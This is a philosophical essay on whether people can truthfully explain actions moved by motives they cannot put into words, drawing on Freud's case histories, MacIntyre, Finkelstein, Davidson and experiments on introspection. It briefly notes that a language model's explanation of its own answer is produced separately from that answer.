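# Can people and AI systems explain their own behaviour when the motive cannot be put into words?

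## What is being asked when someone is asked why she acted?

When people explain their actions, listeners usually treat the explanation as good evidence of why they acted. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how good that evidence is, and part of the disagreement concerns the unconscious. In *The Unconscious, Drive, and Desire in Anglo-Saxon Philosophy and Psychoanalysis*, De la Puente (2021) proposes that philosophers in what he calls the Anglo-Saxon tradition have understood the unconscious either as "fragmentation", a division within the mind, or as "delinguistification", a loss of words. On the delinguistification view, an unconscious motive shows in what a person does, but she cannot say what it is. If people do act on such motives, someone who honestly tries to say why she acted may have no true answer to give. A similar worry applies to AI systems, which answer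 fluently when people ask them to explain their output.

How serious the worry is depends on what counts as an answer. "Why did you do that?" is ambiguous, so a reply can be correct on one reading and wrong on another.

### Three kinds of reason

Suppose a woman votes for the most honest and competent candidate in an election. Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, uses a case like this to distinguish the kinds of reasons philosophers discuss. The candidate's greater honesty and competence are a normative reason to vote for her, which means they count in favour of doing so whether or not the voter has ever thought about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts, since only what is true can count in favour of anything. If the candidate is a crook, her supposed honesty is no reason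 to vote for her, however many people believe in it.

A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which the person acted. If the voter chose the candidate because the candidate seemed honest and competent, the same consideration both favours the vote and motivates it. But a consideration can favour an action without motivating it. In Gascón's second version of the case, the voter ignores the candidate's honesty and votes for her because they were born in the same city, then defends the vote to others by citing honesty and competence. She gives them a good normative reason that had nothing to do with her choice.

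Suppose now that the voter weighed only honesty, but the candidate struck her as honest largely because the candidate dressed neatly. The voter never considered the clothes and would deny that they mattered. They are still an explanatory reason, meaning something that explains why she acted as she did. Gascón takes similar cases from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy: a person yawns because someone nearby has yawned, is aggressive because of a medicine, misses a party out of shyness, or gives a student too high a grade without noticing the influence of the student's neat dress. None of these people acted in light of the thing that explains their behaviour. Dancy prefers to call such things causes rather than reasons. Maria Alvarez, whose threefold division Gascón adopts, replies that a cause can also be a reason, because people cite it when they explain.

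The term "motivating reason" is misleading because it does not cover every motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes goals, desires and emotions because they are not considerations in the light of which anyone acts. Its example is Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. His jealousy is a motive in the broad sense of something that moves a person to act, whether or not the person can say what it is. But his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. When he deliberates, he thinks about what she has done and hardly at all about his own state of mind. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, uses the clearer term "agential reason" for a consideration on which a person acts.

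Sandis also points out that "the reason for her choosing the product was the colour of the packaging" can be true when "her reason for choosing the product was the colour of the packaging" is false. He gives the example of a cow that dies of BSE, the cattle disease, which is the reason for the cow's death, though nobody would call it the cow's reason for dying. In the same way, the clothes were the reason for the vote and honesty was the voter's reason. If the voter says "because she is honest", she correctly answers a listener who wants her agential reason, but leaves out the influence of the clothes, which a psychologist would most like to know about. Sandis accuses some well-known experimenters of confusing these two requests, a charge that matters a good deal for how one reads their results.

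### Sincerity, truth and reliability

Listeners often call an explanation "honest" whether they mean that it is sincere or that it is true. An explanation is sincere if the speaker believes it, and true if it gives what in fact moved her. Gascón describes a student who says that she chose philosophy out of love of knowledge, when what drew her was the subject's high cultural status. She is insincere if she knows this, and sincere but mistaken if she doesn't. Even a lie can be true. A student who privately thinks she chose philosophy out of snobbery, and talks of love of knowledge only to impress, may be wrong about the snobbery and have been moved by love of knowledge after all.

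An explanation can consist entirely of true statements and still be false as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums the house early in the morning. She knows that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may act for both reasons or for only one. If she acted only to annoy the neighbour, then "I won't have time later" is true, but it is not why she vacuumed early.

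Othello is the reverse case. The consideration he acted on was false, because Desdemona was faithful, but he would still report it correctly if he said that he killed her over her infidelity. Philosophers dispute how to describe this. Some say that his reason was a false proposition. Others say that he had only an apparent reason, since it sounds contradictory to say "His reason was that the shop was about to close, but it was not about to close." We can judge self-explanations without settling this dispute, because the test is whether the speaker has correctly identified what she acted on, even if she was wrong about the world.

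Reliability belongs to a way of producing answers rather than to any single answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls a process reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. How large the majority must be is left vague, though it should be well above half. Ordinary perception and memory meet this standard, while wishful thinking and muddled reasoning do not, although either may produce a true belief by luck. Similarly, someone who looks at a clock that stopped at five, and happens to do so at five, forms a true belief by an unreliable method.

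One true answer is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be identifying her motives correctly nine times in ten or guessing between two plausible candidates. One correct answer should raise the listener's confidence in the first possibility from 50 to about 64 per cent, and ten correct answers out of ten, on separate occasions, should raise it above 99. But to count the correct answers, the listener needs an independent way to find out what moved the speaker, and people seldom have one in everyday life.

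A good record also does not show how the speaker arrives at her answers. Gascón considers someone who buys a bottle of water and says that she was thirsty. She is surely right, but a bystander would have said the same, because everybody knows why people usually buy water. Since this common knowledge could have produced her answer, the answer is no evidence of introspective access, meaning a way of learning about one's own mental processes that an observer lacks. A speaker who relies on such knowledge will do well when her motives are ordinary and badly when they are odd, so her reliability depends on which cases one tests. This bears on what philosophers call first-person authority, the special standing that people ordinarily grant one another when they talk about their own minds.

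### How a motive can resist words

Here, a motive is unverbalisable if a person acts on it but cannot at the time express it by ascribing it to herself. "Cannot" covers at least four different situations.

One reason a person may be unable to state her motive is repression, in which something in her keeps the motive out of her awareness. Edward Bernays, a theorist of propaganda and a nephew of Freud, wrote that a man who buys a car may think he wants it for getting about when he really wants it as a symbol of social position, and conceals this from himself. The man could easily say "I want to look successful", but he does not apply the sentence to himself. Sandis, who discusses the passage, objects to the word "really" because he thinks a hidden wish usually explains why a man finds certain considerations persuasive, and does not replace those considerations. There is also reason to be cautious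 about repression itself. Freud held that adults cannot recall early childhood because they repress emotionally charged memories, but Simcock and Hayne (2002), in *Breaking the Barrier?*, note that later studies of ordinary adults found no evidence for this. This finding is about memories, so it leaves open whether people repress motives.

A motive might also never have been put into words. The closest evidence again concerns memory. Simcock and Hayne visited children aged 27, 33 and 39 months at home and taught them to work a "Magic Shrinking Machine". The child pulled a lever, a toy went in, someone turned a handle, and a smaller copy came out. When the experimenters returned six months or a year later, the children could still reproduce 64 per cent of the actions on average, but in words they gave only 21 per cent of the information the experimenters were looking for. By then they had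 learned most of the words needed to describe the game, but no child described it with a word that, according to her parents, she could not say when she first played. The same children did recognise photographs and perform actions for which they had lacked the words at that time.

A fear or a liking that began at that age might also persist without words, though the study did not test this. The result about memory is also open to dispute. Morris and Baker-Ward (2007), in *Fragile But Real*, worked with two-year-olds who did not yet have colour words. Their view is that children have a real but fragile capacity to put preverbal memories into words learned later.

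Sometimes a person cannot name her motive because the language has no term for it. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in 1974 after a professor had repeatedly touched her and made sexual gestures in front of her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had resigned. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, recounts that Wood said she had left for "personal reasons", and the state refused her claim. The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the case famous as an example of people who lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. But Wood probably did understand what had happened to her. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, cites several commentators who find Fricker's reading hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek help next from a feminist group, where someone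 proposed the new term. She clearly lacked a phrase that the official would recognise as a good reason for quitting, so her answer was vague, though hardly false.

Finally, a motive may be too complex or too diffuse to state. Sandis imagines a Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods affect how he reads them. A reference that seems pedestrian to him today might have seemed imaginative yesterday. His mood affects what he believes about each essay, which features he treats as reasons for a grade, and how much weight he gives them. He could learn to say, truthfully, "I was in a bad mood", but that would not tell a student why this essay got this grade, because the mood influenced dozens of small judgements and he could not trace its effect through them. He is not repressing the motive, and a new word would not help him much.

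### Language models and written reasoning

A language model is a computer program that produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts well how a passage will continue, and then train it further to give useful answers. To choose each word, the program does a long calculation over all the text so far, then adds the word to that text and repeats the process. Many current models write out step-by-step working before they answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. This working can shape the answer because the program uses it to calculate what comes next, but the answer also depends on calculations that never appear as text. Suppose a user asks a model which of two applicants to hire, receives a name, and then asks why. The program runs the same procedure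 again on a text that now includes the original question, the answer and the request for an explanation, rather than consulting a stored list of its reasons. The explanation is a separate output with its own causes, and the model can produce an equally fluent one for an answer that somebody else has typed into the conversation in place of its own. The explanation may still be accurate, since the model can draw on the earlier text and perhaps some traces of the earlier calculation, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

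## Why would a motive that cannot be put into words make an explanation false?

The philosopher David Finkelstein has an example about a man called Max, who keeps forgetting to collect his mother from the airport. Suppose Max is angry with her without knowing it, and the anger makes him forget. When a friend asks why he left her waiting again, Max replies that work has been hectic, and he believes it.

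De la Puente writes that when someone acts on an unconscious desire and is asked why, the answer will be "involuntarily and necessarily false", because some interference in their inner world keeps the person from knowing and stating the real motive. He presents this as a consequence of a view that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (2004), in *The Unconscious*, first published in 1958, took over from Ludwig Wittgenstein, but the phrase about necessary falsehood is de la Puente's own. His English dissertation defines an unconscious desire as one that the person cannot express verbally, while his Spanish text, *Una conversación entre la filosofía analítica y el psicoanálisis* (de la Puente Arbaiza, 2021), describes it as one that the person does not express. Only "cannot" could support "necessarily", since people leave many motives unexpressed that they could easily state if asked.

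### What it means to be unable to say it

The idea that unconscious states lack words goes back to Freud. In his 1915 essay "The Unconscious", he proposed that a conscious idea combines an idea of a thing, roughly an image left behind by perception, with an idea of the word for it. An unconscious idea is the idea of the thing alone. He was trying to explain what changes when an idea becomes conscious, having rejected the suggestions that the mind makes a second copy of it or that the same idea stays where it is and changes its state. He was also thinking of schizophrenic patients, who he believed go on using phrases after repressing the ideas that used to go with them. MacIntyre finds the proposal somewhat obscure. De la Puente objects that it treats ideas as objects in a private theatre, a picture of the mind that most philosophers have given up.

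Max knows the word "angry" and presumably uses it of other people all the time, so a missing word doesn't explain his wrong answer. Freud saw that giving someone the words for a motive is not enough to make them aware of it. MacIntyre gives the example of an analyst who tells a patient, "You still fear your father." The patient may agree without becoming aware of his own feelings about his father. So a person can be unable to put a motive into words even when they know the right sentence and think it is true.

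Wittgenstein was suspicious of the idea of hidden mental objects. In the *Blue Book* (1933–34), he imagines people who speak of "unconscious toothache" when a tooth is decaying but does not hurt. He sees no harm in this as long as they realise that they have only adopted a new way of talking about bad teeth, but they go wrong if they imagine an ordinary ache that its owner fails to feel. He thought that psychoanalysts had made a similar mistake about unconscious thoughts. Smith (1999), in *Wittgenstein and MacIntyre*, reads both philosophers as treating the unconscious as a *façon de parler*, a manner of speaking. On this view, to call Max unconsciously angry is to describe how he behaves towards his mother and what he fails to say about it.

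De la Puente suspects that the *Blue Book* also owes something to Freud's essay, which advises people to judge their own puzzling acts as if someone else had done them. But the toothache example doesn't support his thesis, because a man with "unconscious toothache" is right if he tells a dentist that his tooth doesn't hurt.

According to Finkelstein, a mental state is conscious if the person can express it merely by ascribing it to himself. I can tell from Mary's voice and face that she is upset, but I do not usually work out from evidence that I am upset myself. When I say "I'm annoyed", I state a fact about myself and also express the annoyance, much as a frown would. Philosophers call such a statement an avowal. A person can express an unconscious state in other ways, such as through a tone of voice or a habit of being late, but not through an avowal.

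The word "merely" matters because people can also talk about their unconscious states. Suppose Max's therapist persuades him that he resents his mother. Max thinks of the missed flights and of how curt he is on the telephone, and says, "I must be angry with her." He is right, but he inferred it from the evidence, as his therapist did. On Finkelstein's account, Max now believes that he is angry, but the anger itself is still unconscious. It becomes conscious only when he can say "I'm angry with her" as directly as he would say he was angry with a neighbour who had just dented his car.

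Finkelstein's account is a version of the delinguistification model, a name de la Puente borrows from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The rival fragmentation model comes from Donald Davidson and Richard Rorty, who hold that a motive is unconscious when it has lost its logical connections with the rest of a person's beliefs and desires. De la Puente suggests that each model describes a stage of successful therapy. The patient first finds words for the motive, and then has to fit it with everything else he thinks and wants. Finkelstein believes that fragmentation alone cannot explain how conscious states differ from unconscious ones.

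Finkelstein's criterion works best for a simple feeling such as anger. De la Puente points out that Max's reasons for being angry may also be unconscious, and that no single sentence will express them. Max would have to tell a story about himself and his mother, and he would probably tell it differently each time. He would also have to rely on evidence, as people often do when explaining what they did years ago. If avowing a motive means stating it without evidence, people may never be able to avow many complicated motives, even after years of therapy.

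### Purposes and causes

Max's explanation is false only if a correct answer to his friend's question has to mention his anger. In the earlier example, the candidate's neat clothes influenced the vote without being the voter's reason. If unconscious motives influence people only in that way, a sincere explanation can leave them out and still give the person's own reason correctly. De la Puente's claim is much stronger if unconscious motives are purposes, as MacIntyre argues.

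His main example is a nineteen-year-old woman whom Freud described in a lecture published in 1917. Every night before going to bed she removed jugs, clocks and anything else that might fall or make a noise. She inspected the room and put out the light, but soon put it on again to inspect the room once more. She explained that she needed quiet in order to sleep. Freud thought that keeping her awake was the purpose of the ritual, not an unfortunate side effect, because she was afraid of what might happen if she slept. If he was right, her explanation was almost the reverse of the truth.

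Freud traced the fear to her childhood, when she woke in the dark and her parents took her into their bed. MacIntyre treats this as separate from the claim that she was avoiding sleep. Someone could see that she was avoiding sleep without knowing anything about her childhood, and could be right even if the story about her childhood was wrong. Freud did not separate the two claims, and in one passage he described an unconscious motive both as a purpose and as "the driving force behind the act". MacIntyre thinks causes belong in the account mainly to explain why the patient cannot recognise her purpose.

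This is part of a larger argument about describing and explaining. MacIntyre credits Freud with showing people purposes in behaviour that had looked meaningless, and compares him with the great novelists. He is much less impressed by "the unconscious" as the name of a hidden part of the mind. Psychologists can check whether certain childhood experiences go with certain adult traits without mentioning it, and he cannot find a prediction that depends on it. Auerbach's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Freud* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that Freud had a legitimate concept of unconscious mental activity but used it to describe behaviour, not to explain it. MacIntyre adds that Wittgenstein had made a similar point in lectures in 1931–33. In the 2004 preface MacIntyre partly retreats, admitting that he had been too hostile to things nobody can observe, such as repression, and that he had written a good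 deal about reasons and almost nothing about desires.

De la Puente thinks that Freud's case histories already treat unconscious motives as purposes, and he cites another patient from the same lecture. He says that she stained a tablecloth with red ink and called her maid to look at it. In Freud's account the stain was already there, and the woman would run into the room, stand by the table where the maid could not miss the stain, and ring for her. More than ten years before, her husband had been impotent on their wedding night, and the next morning he had poured red ink on the sheet to avoid feeling ashamed in front of the maid who made the bed. De la Puente reads the ritual as an attempt to fight off the shame of that night by making it seem that the husband had not failed. When Freud asked the woman why she did it, she used to say that she did not know, until one day she suddenly saw the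 connection and told him about it.

De la Puente doubts, though, that a purpose still works like an ordinary reason once it has become unconscious. A person can compare a reason with other reasons and decide it is a bad one. The woman at the table could not do this with a purpose she did not know she had, so it drove her to repeat the ritual.

Habermas develops this thought by drawing on the psychoanalyst Alfred Lorenzer. A child can run away from a frightening dog, but not from a wish or feeling of his own that his parents will not tolerate. He can, however, separate the feeling from the words and behaviour that would normally express it. Habermas and Lorenzer apply this to Freud's patient Little Hans, a five-year-old who was terrified of horses. Freud believed that Hans was really afraid of his father. On Lorenzer's account, the word "horse" had taken on part of the meaning of "father"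 for Hans and for nobody else. Hans could say that he was afraid of horses but not that he was afraid of his father. An analyst could still translate his private language, because horses and his father both seemed big and powerful to him.

Habermas says that motives shut out of public language in this way turn into causes. Through repetition they become symptoms, and they drive behaviour almost like forces of nature. He differs here from MacIntyre, who locates the causes elsewhere. But for Habermas the motive still has an aim that the person could in principle learn to state, so his theory fits de la Puente's claim better than the word "cause" suggests. If Hans says that he stays indoors because he is afraid of horses, he leaves out the underlying fear that gives his behaviour its purpose. It is harder to decide whether this makes his answer false or only incomplete, because he certainly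 was afraid of horses.

### The argument step by step

De la Puente does not set his reasoning out formally. Applied to Max, it might go as follows.

1. Max acted on a motive, his anger with his mother.
2. He cannot avow the anger, and he has not learned of it in any other way, such as from a therapist or from watching his own behaviour.
3. When his friend asks why he acted, he sincerely gives an explanation.
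4. A person can name a motive in a sincere explanation only if he can avow it or has learned of it in some other way.
5. So Max's explanation does not name his anger.
6. An explanation of why he acted is true only if it names the motive on which he acted.
7. So Max's explanation is false.
8. Max believes his explanation and could not, at the time, have sincerely given the true one. So the falsehood is involuntary and, given his state of mind, necessary.

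The conclusion follows if the premises are true, although lucky guesses and mixed motives raise problems for steps 4 and 6. I added the second half of step 2 to de la Puente's version, and the argument fails without it. By Finkelstein's criterion, Max's anger is still unconscious when he says on his therapist's advice that he must be angry, yet what he says is true. Step 3 also has a problem, because someone with an unconscious motive gives a false explanation only if she gives an explanation at all. The woman with the tablecloth, for example, correctly told Freud that she did not know why she performed her ritual.

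MacIntyre supports some of these steps but not others. He believes that people act on purposes they are unable to acknowledge, and that they can be sincere when they deny them. In the 2004 preface he describes a man whose bearing and gestures are so angry that other people are wary of him, though he cannot understand why. When his friends tell him he is angry, he vehemently denies it, and he becomes irritated when they insist. His denial is sincere but false. However, the question there is whether he is angry, and if he is, "I'm not angry" must be false. Max's friend asked him why he did something. Max may really have had a hectic week, so showing that his answer is wrong takes a further argument.

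MacIntyre gives more weight than de la Puente does to what people say about their own motives. He compares calling salt soluble with calling a man ambitious. Salt is soluble if it dissolves, and there is nothing more to find out. A man may behave just as an ambitious man would and still not be ambitious, so at some point it is worth asking him. If he admits to ambition, that settles it. If he denies it, he needs to give his listeners another plausible explanation of his behaviour, and if he can, they should change their minds. They have a case of unconscious ambition only if he has no such explanation, and it is close to what Freud meant only if he is also unable to recognise the ambition when they point it out.

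On this account, listeners have to judge how good a man's own explanation is before deciding that he has an unconscious motive. They cannot start from the motive and infer that whatever he says must be false. If his explanation turns out to be poor, he may well have been wrong about himself, but his listeners learn this by examining what he said.

MacIntyre also treats the inability to speak as temporary. He argues that an analyst's interpretation is correct if the patient would avow it once certain obstacles were removed, and that a purpose a person could never avow under any conditions would not count as hers. This fits de la Puente's claim if "necessarily" means "given her present state". But it makes Freud's patients difficult to use as evidence, because MacIntyre sets no deadline for the avowal and accepts that an especially vehement denial may support an interpretation almost as strongly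 as an avowal would. De la Puente also reports the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's objection that a patient may accept an interpretation because the analyst suggested it. If so, the patient's eventual agreement does not show that his original explanation was false, and one would need evidence from outside the consulting room.

De la Puente also attributes to MacIntyre the view that an unconscious desire is one the person cannot put into words. But in the 2004 preface, MacIntyre writes that being adequately aware of oneself is a matter of being realistic in what one does, and does not require being able to put that realism into words. A shy man who arranges his life sensibly around his shyness may know himself well and still be bad at explaining himself. For MacIntyre, then, a motive is unconscious when the person fails to recognise it as his own. Being unable to talk about it is usually a sign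 of this, but it can also mean only that the person is inarticulate.

### Lies, self-deception and involuntary falsehood

A liar says something she believes is false and wants her listener to believe it. Max would be lying if he knew he was angry and blamed his work to avoid an awkward conversation. In the original example, he says what he believes but is mistaken about his own motive. He chooses to answer his friend, since he could have shrugged instead, but he does not choose to give a false answer.

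This affects how far one can blame Max. MacIntyre observes that in ordinary speech, a person is not to blame for pursuing an unconscious purpose until he becomes conscious of it and can decide whether to continue. It seems reasonable to judge what he says about the purpose in the same way. Max's friend may be annoyed with Max for leaving his mother at the airport, but it would be unfair to call Max dishonest.

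Self-deception is harder to classify. If it worked like deceiving somebody else, the same person would have to know the truth in order to hide it and not know it in order to be fooled. MacIntyre's angry man shows how something similar can happen without this contradiction. According to MacIntyre, the man has two unconscious desires, the aggressive one that others see in his manner and a desire not to recognise it. His denial is involuntary in that he does not set out to say anything false, but it isn't a simple mistake either, because he is unconsciously motivated not to find out.

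Philosophers disagree about how much planning this involves. De la Puente discusses Mark Johnston's view that it needs none, because comforting beliefs relieve anxiety and people fall into forming them as they fall into other rewarding habits. De la Puente accepts that a child may learn to take refuge in fantasy this way. But he thinks that choosing a fantasy to suit a particular trouble requires some belief, however dim, about what would help. His best example is the woman with the tablecloth. Following the philosopher David Pears, he reads her ritual as an action whose purpose was to support the false belief that her husband had not been impotent.

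If that reading is right, she was deceiving herself about her wedding night, but she did not explain the ritual falsely, since she admitted that she could not explain it. Conversely, Professor Moody, whose moods affect how he grades essays, may give a false explanation without lying or deceiving himself. He may tell a student that he graded her essay purely on its merits, with no wish to hide his moods from himself, because nothing in his experience of reading the essay revealed that his bad mood had made it seem worse.

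## Must such an explanation be false, or can it be partly or accidentally true?

De la Puente's word "necessarily" is too strong if a person can act on a motive she cannot avow and still answer truthfully when asked why. Whether she can do so depends on how she arrives at her answer and on whether she had more than one motive.

### True answers without an avowal

Once his therapist had persuaded him, Max could name his anger correctly but could not avow it. Burwood's 1981 doctoral thesis, *Reason, Motivation and Behaviour*, describes a similar case, in which a man skips the cracks between paving stones. He learns why he wants to do this and can explain it correctly, but the wish may still feel to him like a mere whim.

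Someone who has no idea what moved her may say so, as Freud's patient with the tablecloth did. De la Puente's claim applies only to people who rationalise, or in Burwood's terms, sincerely offer a false account.

An answer can also be true but uninformative. Burwood describes people who learn to recognise a composer by ear. Someone may have learned that Scarlatti tends to modulate to the relative major halfway through a minor-key piece, and still rely on this rule after forgetting it. When asked why she thinks a piece is by Scarlatti, she says that it sounds like him. Her answer is true, but it leaves out the reason Burwood would ascribe to her.

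An explanation can also be true by luck. Suppose a man who is always late for dinner with his sister reads in a magazine that unpunctual people resent whoever is waiting for them. The theory is false as a general rule, but he applies it to himself and happens to be right. Hubacher Haerle's *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* sets two conditions for knowing one's motive. The belief must pick out something that really helped to cause the action, and it must not be true by accident. The man meets only the first condition, so he does not know his motive. His explanation is still true, contrary to de la Puente's claim that it would be false.

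A defender of the claim could reply that repression rules out this kind of luck. If the man has an unconscious wish not to recognise his resentment, like the angry man in MacIntyre's preface, he will find some reason to think that the magazine is wrong about him. That seems plausible, but it would make lucky guesses rare, not impossible. The reply also doesn't cover motives that go unstated for more ordinary reasons than repression. Professor Moody, whose moods affect his grading, has no particular reason to deny it, and might realise the truth if a colleague joked about it.

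In another of Burwood's cases, a woman wants to attract someone's attention and believes that she would do so by entering the room alone, after a pause. She is aware of both the wish and the belief, and could put the wish into words at any moment. She busies herself with something outside the door until the others have gone in, and thinks that this is what delayed her. She doesn't realise that she acted on the wish. So being able to put a motive into words is not enough for a true explanation either, because the person must also connect the motive with what they did.

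### When several motives are at work

The examples so far have each involved a single motive. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who signs a petition partly because she admires the man promoting it. She knows that her admiration does not justify signing, but she is sure it was one of the things that most influenced her. Nobody would call her explanation false just because she had other motives too.

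Hubacher Haerle thinks much of the pessimism about self-knowledge depends on forgetting this. His "myth of the one true motive" is the assumption that every action has a single true cause, so anyone who names a different one is wrong. He finds a trace of it in Davidson, who wrote that a person with two reasons may be wrong about "which motive made you do it". Hubacher Haerle suggests two sources for the myth. People picture causation as one billiard ball striking another, and they want their actions to be clearly good or clearly bad, which is easier if each action has only one motive.

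In one of Burwood's examples, a philosopher argues fiercely and refuses to give way. She says that she wants to get at the truth, and she does, but she also has an unconscious wish to outdo a hated sibling. Her explanation is false if the rivalry alone caused her behaviour, even though her love of truth is real. It is incomplete if both motives contributed, whether both were needed or either would have been enough on its own. Some later psychoanalysts called an action "overdetermined" in the latter case. She would give the same explanation with equal sincerity in all three cases.

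Even if she would have argued just as fiercely without the rivalry, that would not show that she argued out of love of truth. Burwood compares this to an unwatered plant in a dark corner. Lack of light would eventually have killed it, but if it died of thirst first, the darkness did not kill it. Similarly, her love of truth may have been strong enough to produce a fierce argument and still have played no part in this one.

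Hubacher Haerle uses the possibility of several motives against two kinds of sceptic. The psychologist Nick Chater holds that there are no motives to discover, and that interpreting real people is no different from interpreting characters in a novel. Others, including Timothy Wilson and the philosopher John Doris, allow that people sometimes identify their motives correctly. But Hubacher Haerle argues that their view implies people do so less than half the time, which is too seldom for knowledge. Both kinds of sceptic rely on experiments in which people, when asked for their reasons, did not mention something that had influenced their choices. In the best known, which Wilson and Richard Nisbett published in 1977, people's choice of stockings was correlated with the position of each pair on display.

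Hubacher Haerle replies that if an action can have several causes, a shopper who says "it looked the nicest" may be right even though position influenced her too. Position may also have made one pair look nicer than the others, and so affected her choice through the reason she gave. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) questions whether position was a cause at all, since people may have been judging the stockings one after another from left to right. If so, the answer the experimenters were looking for, that position influenced the choice, would have been wrong.

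Wilson's example of a hidden influence is a customer who orders a chicken sandwich instead of her usual burger and says she chose it because it tastes good and is a little healthier. Earlier that day she passed a very overweight person, which made her think about her own weight, though she doesn't realise it. Hubacher Haerle sees nothing wrong with her explanation, because although it leaves out what prompted her thoughts, every explanation leaves something out. Sandis similarly holds that people often state correctly what they acted on without knowing why it struck them as a reason.

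The reply works well for influences like the encounter in the street, but less well for hidden purposes. Freud's young patient may have been partly right about her bedtime ritual if a fear of sleeping made her more sensitive to noise and she removed the clocks because of the noise. But noise does not explain why she kept putting the light back on. If the purpose of the whole ritual was to stay awake, "to help me sleep" does not describe an earlier or later step in the same chain of causes.

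Hubacher Haerle admits that he cannot deal with choice blindness in the same way. In these experiments, people choose one of two things, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and they readily explain why they chose it. He doubts that the results apply much to ordinary life, where nobody swaps people's choices. This is a fair point about how often people go wrong, but they still might not notice when they do, since people in the experiments apparently found it easy to give reasons for a choice they had not made.

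Hubacher Haerle's argument shows that an explanation can be true even though the speaker missed an important influence, so experimenters cannot count every such explanation as an error, but it does not show that the explanation is true. He says that the evidence fits either reading, and he thinks this is enough to leave the sceptic with the burden of proof.

He also raises the difficulty that a person might reliably pick out a cause that hardly mattered. In the experiments, position predicted people's choices much better than the reasons they gave. One could therefore require a person to name a relevant cause before crediting her with knowing her motive. Hubacher Haerle is not convinced this is needed, but he thinks people could often meet the requirement if they had more time and could talk to friends, keep a diary or see a therapist.

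De la Puente, who thinks a complicated motive needs a story that changes with each telling, has his own doubts about relevance. He quotes the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought it impossible to determine how much of a decision was due to sexual motives and how much to others. Anyone who picks out one of an action's many motives therefore risks giving it more weight than it had. Two tellings of the same story might both be true in what they include and differ only in emphasis. But if most actions have many motives, someone who cannot state one of them may still be able to state another, which is hard to reconcile with de la Puente's earlier claim.

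### A mind in parts

Davidson, Rorty and the philosopher Marcia Cavell start from a different problem, which is how people can act irrationally. For Davidson, a belief or desire is what it is only because of its logical connections with many others. In an irrational action, a group of beliefs and desires is separated from the rest and drives behaviour without being constrained by them. According to *Does Freudian Theory Resolve “The Paradoxes of Irrationality”?*, he considered this division necessary to explain how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it.

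Davidson illustrates such causes with two people. Suppose I want you to come into my garden, so I plant a beautiful flower there. You see it and come in. My desire caused you to enter, but it was not your reason for entering, and you may not have known about it. Davidson thinks something similar can happen within one person. Rorty goes further and identifies the unconscious with a second set of beliefs and desires, coherent enough to pass for another person in the same body. The two sets affect each other, but they do not normally converse.

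If that is right, someone who explains her own action may be like the visitor to the garden. "I came in to look at the flower" is true, but it leaves out the desire that explains why the flower is there. Arguing with her about her stated reasons would also be of little use, since changing her mind about them would not change the beliefs and desires she cannot access directly. To learn about those, she would have to watch what she does, much as a friend would.

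Cavell thinks the division begins when a small child has fears but not yet the words or concepts to deal with them, takes refuge in fantasy, and makes a habit of it. In later work she compares these processes to skills and conditioned responses, which people show in what they do and need not be able to describe. De la Puente objects that a defence against anxiety involves seeing a situation as dangerous and choosing some way to deal with it. If unconscious defences were merely like skills, a person explaining her behaviour might have no belief to state, whereas on de la Puente's view that person has a belief and is failing to state it.

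A person can be cut off from a motive and still be able to talk about it, however. Davidson takes an example from a footnote of Freud's about a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into the bushes. On his way home he begins to worry that the branch is now sticking out and might hurt someone, so he jumps off the tram, goes back and returns it to the path. He could explain each step, but not why he went back when, as Davidson tells it, he had concluded that on balance it was better not to. Davidson's answer is that "for this the agent has no reason", and the man would be right to say the same.

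De la Puente gives an example of the reverse, in which a man is unaware of a motive that fits well with everything else he wants. After a bitter quarrel, he leaves his umbrella at his fiancée's house, which gives him a reason to go back and make up with her. De la Puente credits the philosopher Robert Audi with showing that unconsciously motivated actions like this can be rational. The man wants to reconcile, and leaving the umbrella is a sensible way to bring that about, so his motive need not be disconnected from the rest of his mind. De la Puente concludes that Rorty was too quick to treat Davidson's account of irrationality as a definition of the unconscious.

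The umbrella example is also the best argument for some kind of necessity. Burwood points out that nobody can forget something out of a conscious motive for forgetting it, because to that extent the forgetting would fail. If the man had been able to think "I'm leaving this here so that I can come back", he would have left the umbrella on purpose, not forgotten it. So he had to be unaware of his motive at the time. Yet when his fiancée telephones and he says "I forgot it", his explanation is true but incomplete.

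### How far can a listener trust a sincere explanation?

A weaker claim than de la Puente's survives these objections. If a person can neither avow her motive nor work it out from evidence, she will usually leave it out of any sincere explanation she gives. Her explanation is false if what she names instead did not move her, and incomplete if it did. She may name the hidden motive by luck, but she will not know that she is right.

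The implications for a listener depend partly on how common such motives are. In an invented example, speakers explain 1,000 actions, and for 200 of them they cannot state their only real motive. They tell the truth about nine in ten of the other 800 and lie about the rest. They never lie about the 200, because they believe what they say, but only one in ten of those explanations is right, through luck or a good inference.

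| Invented figures | True | Lies | Sincere but false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker can state the motive | 720 | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| Speaker cannot state the motive | 20 | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| All explanations | 740 | 80 | 180 | 1,000 |

Overall, 74 per cent of the explanations are true. In general, the share of true explanations is (1 − *u*)*a* + *ug*, where *u* is the share of actions with motives that the speaker cannot state, *a* is the accuracy of her explanations when she can state the motive, and *g* is their accuracy when she cannot. If *a* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1, fewer than half of the explanations are true only when *u* is more than one half. People could therefore have many motives they cannot put into words and still explain themselves correctly most of the time.

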